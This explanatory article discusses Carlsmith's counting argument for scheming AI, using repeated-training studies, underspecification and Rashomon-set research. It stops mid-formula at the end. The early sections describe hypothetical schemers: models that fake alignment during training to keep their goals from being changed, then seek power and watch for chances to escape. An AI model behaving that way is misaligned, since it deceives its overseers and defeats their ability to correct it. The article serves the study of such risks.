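# Random seeds and the counting argument for scheming: what repeated training runs show about how far data fixes a model's goals

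## What can repeated training runs tell us about scheming?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights to random values and show the network examples in shuffled order. After each small batch, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, two training runs of the same network on the same data end with different weights. The two networks often behave almost alike, but sometimes they diverge, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

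That variation bears on a debate about scheming in AI. Some researchers fear that a capable model could behave well in training purely to gain power later, for goals its developers never intended. Such a model is called a *schemer*. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) set out the argument that he thinks underlies most others for expecting schemers. It starts from the claim that many possible goals would fit the training. If so, training the same network repeatedly should show how far the data determine its goals.

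### Seeds, runs and recipes

A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula, and the *seed* is the number that starts the formula. The same seed gives the same sequence. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), the seed in an ordinary network determines the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Image classifiers often add data augmentation, which makes small random changes to each picture. A *run* is one training of a network from start to finish. The *recipe* is everything about training except chance: the data, architecture, objective and settings. Two runs of one recipe differ only in seed or hardware noise.

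Random seeds do not control hardware noise. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested this effect in cuDNN, a library of routines for these processors. Developers can switch it off, which slows training by about 15%, but they cannot seed it. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once all randomness was removed from the algorithm. With the same setup on graphics processors, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished networks still made noticeably different predictions.

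The same noise can look trivial in an average score. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times from one seed. The generator's FID, a standard score for how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, varied with a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the random choices varied. The smaller figure is below the score's own sampling error (0.119). The two findings do not conflict, because an average can stay nearly the same while individual answers change.

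A rounding error can grow into a visible difference because training amplifies small differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used a set-up in which fixed seeds reproduced the same network every time. It compared pairs of short runs that had identical seeds, except that one run in each pair started with a single weight slightly changed. The finished networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions, compared with about 8.5% for pairs with entirely different seeds.

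Small language models show something similar. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models of 300 million weights under each of three conditions and compared their loss, the error measure that training minimises. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Either source of randomness alone produced nearly the whole spread. That matters more than the gaps between these figures, which mean little with five models per condition.

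A recipe, then, does not determine a model. It determines a probability distribution over models, the *outcome distribution*, and each run is one draw from it. Write $M(R,s)$ for the model that recipe $R$ yields with seed $s$. For any property $A$ that a model either has or lacks,

$$P(A \mid R) = \Pr_s\big[M(R,s)\ \text{has}\ A\big]$$

is the share of seeds that lead to a model with $A$. Whether this particular model is a schemer is one question, and how often this recipe would produce schemers is another. A developer who trains one large model sees a single draw.

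### What the training data leave open

Inputs drawn in the same way as the training data are *in-distribution*, and inputs that differ from it systematically are *out-of-distribution*. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk on the same fear, gives an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A classifier is trained on pictures in which every object of one shape is blue and every object of another shape is red. On new pictures of this kind, which are in-distribution, a network that sorts by colour and a network that sorts by shape always give the same answer. If the colours are swapped, the pictures are out-of-distribution and the two networks give different answers on all of them.

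The training data doesn't favour either rule, yet Hubinger reports that networks in this situation always learn colour. The cause is *inductive bias*, which Carlsmith describes as whatever, apart from the training data, leads a learning process to one solution rather than another.

The same gap appears in agents that pursue goals. A *goal* is what a system steers towards across many situations, rather than what it does in any one of them. Hubinger recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. Carlsmith gives a cleaner case in a thought experiment in which developers reward a model for getting gold coins, and coins are the only round gold things it ever encounters. A model that wants gold coins and one that wants round gold things would then earn exactly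 the same reward, so no amount of training on those data will separate the two goals.

More data would help with coins, but it may not always help. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that even data that would uniquely identify aligned behaviour to a perfect learner can contain simpler patterns that a real learner's inductive biases will favour.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith assumes a model that makes plans in pursuit of objectives, and a training process that scores its behaviour with a *reward* over some stretch of time, the *episode*. He sorts the models that would score well by their reasons for doing so. A "training saint" wants what the developers reward. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. Some models pursue a different goal that happens to go along with reward, like the model that loves round gold things. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, and it scores well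 to gain power for itself or for other AIs. To scheme, a model has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and judge that scoring well now serves its later goals. The usual reason given for this judgement is that training would alter the model's goals if it scored badly, but leave them more or less intact if it scored well.

Other writers use "deceptive alignment" to mean nearly the same thing as scheming. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as an AI system pursuing a long-horizon goal that it knows we do not want, and deliberately disempowering humans to achieve it. The paper rates its likelihood as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on inductive biases and on how people deploy the system.

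The *counting argument* runs as follows in Carlsmith's report:

1. To earn high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals, so long as they reach beyond the episode and scheming really is a good way to serve them.
3. In that sense, there are more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

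In the coin example, a saint has to value gold coins within the episode, but a schemer can value paperclips, staples, or happiness over all of time, because each gives it the same reason to collect coins for now.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he does not accept it as it stands. He questions the step from one class containing more models to SGD being likelier to pick a model from that class. The step works if SGD is equally likely to land on any individual model that scores well, but SGD may favour one class of models as a whole. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and you do not know which food he likes, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he had dinner.

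The problem is easier to see as odds. Let $N_S$ and $N_O$ be the numbers of schemers and of other models that score well, and let $w_S$ and $w_O$ be the average probability with which training picks any one model from each group. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{other})} = \frac{N_S}{N_O} \times \frac{w_S}{w_O}.$$

The strict counting argument compares the number of schemer-like goals with the number of other goals, and assumes that training is equally likely to produce any one of them. (Goals can't be counted individually, so "number" stands in for a measure of volume, as Carlsmith notes.) In his example, there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a figure he says he made up. If one step of gradient descent can halve the goals that remain possible, a preference for non-schemers worth 100 steps cancels that advantage, and a very large run may involve more than a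 million steps. The arithmetic shows that the count alone tells us very little about whether training produces a schemer, but it doesn't show that SGD would prefer non-schemers.

Carlsmith instead puts weight on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong further reason to think training would not select a schemer. The number of ways still matters. He would not give the same weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that would require one particular odd goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he worries that it moves him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

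Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%, which he describes as a gut feeling. The estimate is for a coherently goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. Some of his reasons for not going higher are separate from the counting argument. A schemer must spend computation on deciding to play along and on watching for chances to escape, and its goals might change during training anyway, which would defeat the purpose of scheming.

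### Two premises, and the one a seed can test

The counting argument for scheming needs two premises. The first is that many different goals fit the training data, and the second is that training will probably produce one of those that would make the model a schemer. Either premise could be false while the other is true. For example, a thousand goals might fit the data, yet training might produce the same harmless one in almost every run.

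Seed studies seem to directly test the claim that the data leave many goals open. The runs share the same data, objective and architecture, so if the resulting models have different goals, the data cannot have fixed the goal. Hubinger uses evidence of this kind to contrast two pictures of training. Under "high path dependence", runs of the same process can end in very different models. His example is a set of copies of BERT, an early language model, that researchers fine-tuned on the same data, some of which generalised alike and others quite differently. Under "low path dependence", all runs converge on essentially the same simple solution.

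Carlsmith is wary of the label because it lumps together several questions. The first is whether a new random starting point would change the result, the second is whether a slightly different training recipe would, and the third is whether it matters that SGD has to build a model bit by bit, when it might have built something else if it could jump straight to the end. Repeated runs address only the first question, along with the effect of the other random choices.

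Differences between runs show that the training data left something undetermined, but agreement does not show that the data settled it, because a strong inductive bias would also make the runs agree. In the coloured-shapes example, every run picks colour even though the data also fit shape.

The claim about where the probability falls is harder to establish, and people disagree about whether variation between seeds supports it. Work by Chris Mingard and collaborators, which both Hubinger and Carlsmith discuss, suggests that SGD behaves roughly like drawing random starting weights repeatedly until one set performs well. If that is right, the probability of a schemer is the share of well-performing starting weights that encode one, which can't be determined from a list of conceivable goals.

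### Outputs, mechanism and goal

"The runs agree" can mean several things, because two networks can agree or differ at three levels.

*Outputs* are the answers a network gives. The pairs of networks that gave different predictions about 8.5% of the time differ at this level. The *mechanism* is the computation that produces those outputs. Two networks may both add two-digit numbers without a mistake, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up sums in a stored table. Two agents with different *goals* may both collect every coin in training, one by steering towards coins and the other by steering towards anything round and gold.

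Two networks can match at one level and differ at another. The two adding networks give the same answer to every two-digit sum but use different methods, and the one with the table would fail on a three-digit sum. Two agents that both want coins may take different routes to them, or one may be clumsier. Two agents might also plan in much the same way and differ only in their goals. It is unclear how cleanly a goal separates from the rest of the mechanism in a real network. Carlsmith thinks the separation is quite likely messy, with goals spread over a tangle of local habits and heuristics.

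A model's outputs reveal least about its goals when it is scheming. As Hubinger points out, a schemer behaves in training like a model that sincerely wants what its developers want, because it is trying to look aligned. The match may be imperfect, since the schemer's extra reasoning may lower its performance somewhat. But a hundred runs could still produce both kinds of model with nearly the same scores.

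Schemers with different goals would be just as hard to tell apart. If one run yields a model that wants paperclips and another yields a model that wants staples, both have the same reason to perform well, and their goals make no difference to their behaviour until they have a chance at power. Carlsmith raises the possibility that a schemer's goal could drift during training without affecting its score. Runs that produce schemers with very different goals could therefore vary less in training behaviour than runs that produce honest models with roughly the same goal but different levels of skill.

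## How differently do networks behave on new data when only the seed changes?

Networks trained with different seeds sometimes get similar scores on unfamiliar data, but in other cases one network answers most questions correctly while another answers none.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Before 2019, researchers had trained small networks many times on artificial tasks, deliberately leaving certain examples out of the training data, and found that some runs generalised one way and some another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) asked whether the same thing happens with natural text that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

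McCoy and colleagues used BERT, the early language model in Hubinger's example, which had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. They fine-tuned it 100 times, meaning they trained 100 copies further on a narrower task. The task was natural language inference, in which the model has to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from a public dataset called MNLI. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer on top of BERT varied.

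On new MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

The second test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that checks whether a model uses sentence structure or a shortcut. In MNLI, a sentence that implies another often shares many words with it, so a model can do well by predicting that a sentence implies anything built from its own words. HANS includes pairs for which this prediction is wrong. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. Other pairs test two narrower shortcuts, one of which is predicting that a sentence implies any unbroken string of words inside it.

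All the copies did well when the shortcuts gave the right answer. When the subject and object were swapped, as with the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would score 50%, because there are only two possible answers in HANS, that the first sentence implies the second or that it doesn't. Across all the pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

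The seed made a large difference to how a copy handled swapped subjects but almost none to how it handled passives. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", yet no copy got more than 4% of such passive sentences right.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that small random factors decide which one a training run reaches. To reduce this variation, they suggest models with stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They also expect the copies to differ even more if BERT were pretrained again for each one.

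### Underspecification and stress tests

A year later, a large team, mostly at Google, gave the problem a name and looked for it in other fields. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data. If those models behave differently elsewhere, the ordinary test can't tell the developer which kind they have. (The full set of near-best models within a class is also known as its Rashomon set.)

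Their simplest example has only two adjustable numbers. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts determine this difference but not the two numbers separately. A transmission rate of 0.7 per day with a two-day infectious period gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.3 with a ten-day period. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the version a fitting procedure returns depends on the arbitrary starting value chosen for the infectious period, $D$.

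For neural networks, nobody can write down the equally good solutions in this way, so the team sampled them. They trained the same model several times, changing something that should not matter, such as the seed, and confirmed that the models scored almost the same on ordinary test data. Then they ran *stress tests*, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some compare performance across subgroups, some use data that differ from the training data in a known way, and some change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

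A difference in stress-test scores counts as evidence of underspecification if it is large, the ordinary score does not predict it, and it reflects a systematic difference between the models. This separates underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong cue helps on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Since the marks help in training, one would expect every run to learn to rely on them, whereas with underspecification only some runs would.

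In one set of experiments, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Mean accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation rose less for other kinds of damage, to 0.8 points for reduced contrast and 0.3 for altered brightness. The copies that did best on ordinary pictures did not reliably do best on damaged ones.

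Another set tested whether language models rely on stereotypes. The team pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The stress test used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to someone with a named occupation. It measured the correlation between a model's guesses about gender and the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy on the task was a poor predictor of it. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different *types* of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

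The team also repeated McCoy and colleagues' experiment with these models. After fine-tuning, HANS scores differed systematically between the five pretraining runs. This supports the suspicion that the pretraining seed matters too, but it doesn't show how much wider the spread among the original 100 copies would have been if their pretraining seeds had also varied.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) tested more directly how pretraining affects the same kind of gender bias. For each of several BERTs pretrained from different seeds, researchers trained five pronoun-resolution models and averaged their bias scores. The averages had a spread of about 0.11 around 0.45. If the pretraining seed had no effect, mixing the models at random should have given a similar spread, but it gave only 0.05. To check this, the researchers trained 25 more pronoun models on some of the BERTs. The average scores of most of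 those BERTs moved closer together, but one was an outlier, scoring 0.203 away from the BERT chosen for comparison. The pretraining seed did affect bias, though much of the effect came from a single unusual run.

### Runs that fall into groups

McCoy and colleagues had guessed that their copies of BERT had settled on different solutions, and Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence for this by looking at the models' weights. They took the same BERT models and mixed them in pairs. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two trained networks, then

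$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

is a network somewhere on the straight line between them. When the loss stays low all the way along the line, the two networks lie in the same *basin*, a region of weights that all work well. When the mixed networks do worse than the average of the two originals, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest gap between the two:

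$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

The BERT models fell into two basins, whereas image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model had shared a single basin in earlier work. The larger group tended to use shortcuts that require some grasp of sentence structure, and the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Although Juneja and colleagues measured the loss only on ordinary MNLI examples, a model's group helped predict its score on HANS. They found similar groups among models trained to spot duplicate questions on Quora, and those groups differed in how they handled questions with rearranged words.

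More training does not reliably move a run from one group to the other. Some of the shortcut-using models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but models in the middle of a group became more firmly part of it. Models near the boundary behaved a little like both groups, and the groups also differed somewhat in their scores on ordinary examples.

A similar split appeared in a study of vision. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, took image models that had already learned to match photographs with captions and trained them further to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. One type of model was trained on random squiggles and tested on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real objects. Four of the five seeds scored nearly 100% on these new kinds of object,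 and the fifth did much worse. With a different type of network, trained on handwritten characters, three seeds scored above 80% and two did much worse.

No other combination of network and training set in the study split this way. Five seeds are also too few to tell whether the true failure rate is one in ten or one in two. The study's main result is the median of five runs, which hides a single bad seed. A reader who saw only the 97.8% figure for the squiggle-trained model would not know that one run in five had failed to generalise.

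### Training data that fit two rules

With ordinary text or photographs, it is hard to say exactly which rules the training data allow. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a task that two known rules could solve. They trained networks to label strings of parentheses true or false. In every true example, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses matched and the parentheses were properly nested, as in "(())". In every false example, neither condition held. A network could therefore score perfectly on these examples by counting or by checking the nesting. To see which rule a network had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as "))((", in which the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

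They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the new strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, while 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. These totals mix the effects of the seed and the recipe, because the researchers also varied network size and weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. To isolate chance, they trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Changing the starting weights mattered about as much as changing the data order. At the extremes, either change alone moved accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 points.

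The variation in outcomes is especially clear among the smallest networks. Thirty of them had one layer and trained without weight decay. On the new strings, 12 followed the counting rule, and the other 18 answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. That rule doesn't fit the training data, because it gets half of the false examples wrong. The 18 networks scored too well on familiar strings to have used it there. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of input they were trained on. If so, a list of the rules that fit the training data can omit the rule a network will use on new data.

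The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow on new strings by examining its attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input the network draws on. In some networks, a head tracked the places where a string had closed more parentheses than it had opened. Of the larger networks with such a head, 96% leaned towards the nesting rule on new strings, though 32% of the networks that leaned that way had no such head. The runs therefore already differed internally before the networks were tested on new data. But the heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled one type, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely.

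Pretraining can leave similar differences that show up only after further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect cities. Each fine-tuning example used only cities in the Americas or only cities outside them. The test examples mixed the two groups.

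The pretraining losses of all 278 runs were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 runs reached 30%, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, so choosing runs by that loss would hardly have helped. Repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds usually changed the result much less than repeating the pretraining. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another, neither part alone reproduced a run's success or failure. Good results depended on the particular combination of the two.

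### Real differences and test-set noise

Two networks can also get different scores because one happened to do well on the particular questions in the test, and another set of questions might reverse their order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, measured how much of the variation between runs is of this kind. He trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and repeated each training configuration 60,000 times.

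With the longest training, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test pictures in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the best seeds' advantage was mostly luck on those particular pictures.

The reason is that the networks' mistakes were almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one picture and 60.7% recognised another. If these successes were unrelated, about 21.97% of networks should recognise both, and the actual figure was 21.83%. This gives a way to subtract the noise. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get picture $i$ wrong, and $V$ the variance between runs in the error rate on a test of $n$ pictures. The variance in the runs' true error rates is then estimated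 by

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The sum is the variance that independent mistakes alone would produce, and any variance beyond that comes from real differences between seeds. For the long runs, the real standard deviation was only 0.033 points, so practically every seed was equally good on new pictures of the same kind.

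Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and unfamiliar data. In the first case, he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so some runs of the larger model really were better than others. In the second, he trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet. Their real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the main test set and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. Jordan says the reason for this increase is unknown.

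This noise could not have produced the widest gaps in the other studies, such as one copy of BERT scoring 0% on swapped subjects and another 66%. Smaller differences might be noise, and D'Amour and colleagues checked theirs on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The standard deviation between their 50 classifiers was only 0.2 points, but that was more than they would expect if errors fell randomly among the networks. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the spread was about what chance would produce.

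### How typical are the large differences?

The spread between runs depends enormously on the test, even among tests that all use unfamiliar data:

| Test | Networks | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects in unusual settings | 50 image classifiers (D'Amour and colleagues) | 0.2 |
| Drawings of familiar objects | 1,000 image classifiers (Jordan) | 0.26 |
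| Heavily pixelated photographs | 50 image classifiers (D'Amour and colleagues) | 2.4 |
| Sentence pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut | 100 copies of BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 12 |
| The same, with subject and object swapped | 100 copies of BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 17 |

The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ and only Jordan's figure has the test-set noise removed. But the largest spreads come from tests that researchers built to separate two ways of solving the training task. Researchers built HANS because they suspected that models were using shortcuts that MNLI does not penalise. Within HANS, McCoy and colleagues concentrated on the word-overlap pairs because results on those varied most, while results on the other five broad categories were reasonably consistent. Li and colleagues went further and constructed their training data so that two rules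 would fit it perfectly.

A large spread on such a test shows that the seed *can* decide how a network generalises when the training data allow more than one outcome, but it is only weak evidence of how often that happens. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of unfamiliar situations chosen without knowing where the runs disagree, and none of these studies has one.

The studies could also understate the variation. A few dozen seeds sample only some of the models a training recipe can produce, and D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative for this reason. Stress tests also find only the differences that researchers thought to look for. The 100 copies of BERT looked almost interchangeable on MNLI, and their differences only showed up when they were tested on sentences that swapped the doctor and the lawyer.

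## How many equally accurate models can one dataset support?

Long before McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, statisticians knew that one dataset can support many good models. Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect* in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell different stories.

In Breiman's simplest example, a scientist has measured 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses only five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. Scientists who fitted different equations would draw quite different conclusions about which variables matter.

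More flexible models behaved the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, drawing new starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He didn't report how often each solution came up.

### The set of near-best models

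To study this effect mathematically, researchers collect all the good models into one set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all linear rules that use a given list of variables, and let $L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$. If $f^*$ is the best model in the class, the *Rashomon set* with margin $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

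If the loss is the error rate, the best model is wrong 30% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, then the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 31% of the time. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead compares each model with a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is.

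Fisher and colleagues aim to describe the whole Rashomon set instead of a single model. They measure how much a model relies on a variable by scrambling that variable and seeing how far the loss rises. A value of 2 means the loss doubles, and a value of 1 means it doesn't change. They then report the highest and lowest values in the set.

They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people's risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they studied models that predict its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and variables that might stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

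### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Two near-best models can work differently and still give everyone the same prediction. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied cases where the predictions conflict, which they call *predictive multiplicity*. They compare a baseline $f_0$, the model a developer would normally deploy, with the other near-best models on $n$ people.

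*Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one other near-best model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other near-best model:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)], \qquad \delta = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)].$$

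The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. Ambiguity allows a different rival model for each person, while discrepancy requires one rival for everybody.

Suppose a bank tests three models on ten past borrowers. One model relies on income, one on savings and one on credit history, and each predicts eight of the ten outcomes correctly. In the table, + means repayment and − means default.

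| Borrower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | + | + | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| Income model | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| Savings model | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| Credit-history model | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − |

With the income model as the baseline, the savings model gives different predictions for borrowers 1 and 3, and the credit-history model for borrowers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Discrepancy is the larger of these disagreements, four out of ten, or 40%. Ambiguity counts every borrower whose prediction changes under at least one of the two models. That is borrowers 1 to 5, or 50%. Switching to either model would change at most four predictions, but five borrowers' predictions depend on which of the three models the bank chooses.

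Accuracy limits discrepancy. In a yes-or-no problem, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues write this limit as $\delta \le 2L(f_0) + \varepsilon$. The bank's models each make two errors, so any two can disagree on at most 40% of people, and the income and credit-history models disagree that often.

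Ambiguity can be much higher. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and four linear rules, each of which classifies 75 people correctly. Any two rules give different predictions for 50 people, but nobody gets the same prediction from all four, so ambiguity is 100%.

On real data, they searched the whole class of linear models. To measure discrepancy, they used an optimisation program to find the model that disagreed most with the baseline while staying within the error margin. To measure ambiguity, they found, for each person, the most accurate model that gave the opposite prediction from the baseline, and checked whether it fell within the same margin.

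On a dataset of 5,380 records used to predict rearrest, the best linear model had a training error of 32.7%. Replacing it with another linear model whose error was within one percentage point could change up to 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one such model (the ambiguity). Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity at that margin ranged from 4% to 53%.

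### Arbitrary decisions and rival explanations

The choice of model affects some groups more than others. In one of Marx and colleagues' datasets, on violent reoffending, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reported a different pattern for models that estimate the risk of rearrest, with ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. The amount of multiplicity in that study also varied considerably with the performance measure used to define "near-best". Ambiguity therefore depends on the model class, the margin and the performance measure as well as the dataset.

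Multiplicity may also let developers choose a model that treats groups more equally, with little or no loss of accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model drawn at random from the Rashomon set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory model in it, which is a reason to search for that model. But a fairness criterion may not narrow the choice to a single model. When Marx and colleagues used such a criterion to choose among near-best models for the rearrest data, 102 models came within 1% of the best on that criterion too.

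*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites evidence that requiring equal treatment of groups can make individual predictions more arbitrary, and that the people affected tend to see this arbitrariness as unfair.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues (2023) found that predictions for some people vary so much between trained models that the decision is effectively arbitrary. They measured this variation with a score called self-consistency and built a combined model that declines to answer when its prediction would be arbitrary. The combined model did reasonably well on accuracy and fairness, but they concluded that arbitrariness is so common that it is arguably unreasonable to give those measures much weight in practice. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), attributes the variation to which examples end up in the training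 data, so these results do not show how many decisions would flip if only the seed changed.

Two models can also reach the same decision about a person for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) credits Black, Raghavan and Barocas with separating predictive multiplicity from *procedural multiplicity*, in which equally good models rely on different internal mechanisms. In the bank example, the income model and the savings model both turn down borrower 2, but the correct explanation of that decision depends on which model the bank uses.

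The same concern applies to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and another training run could give an equally good model that works quite differently inside. It proposes fixing a list of concepts before training and making every model build its outputs from them. This change to training narrows the set but doesn't show how much ordinary runs differ.

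### How large is a Rashomon set?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measure the set by its share of the whole model class, the *Rashomon ratio*. Let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over the class that specifies how much weight each model gets. The ratio is

$$\Pr_{f \sim \rho}\big[f \in \mathcal{F}_\varepsilon\big],$$

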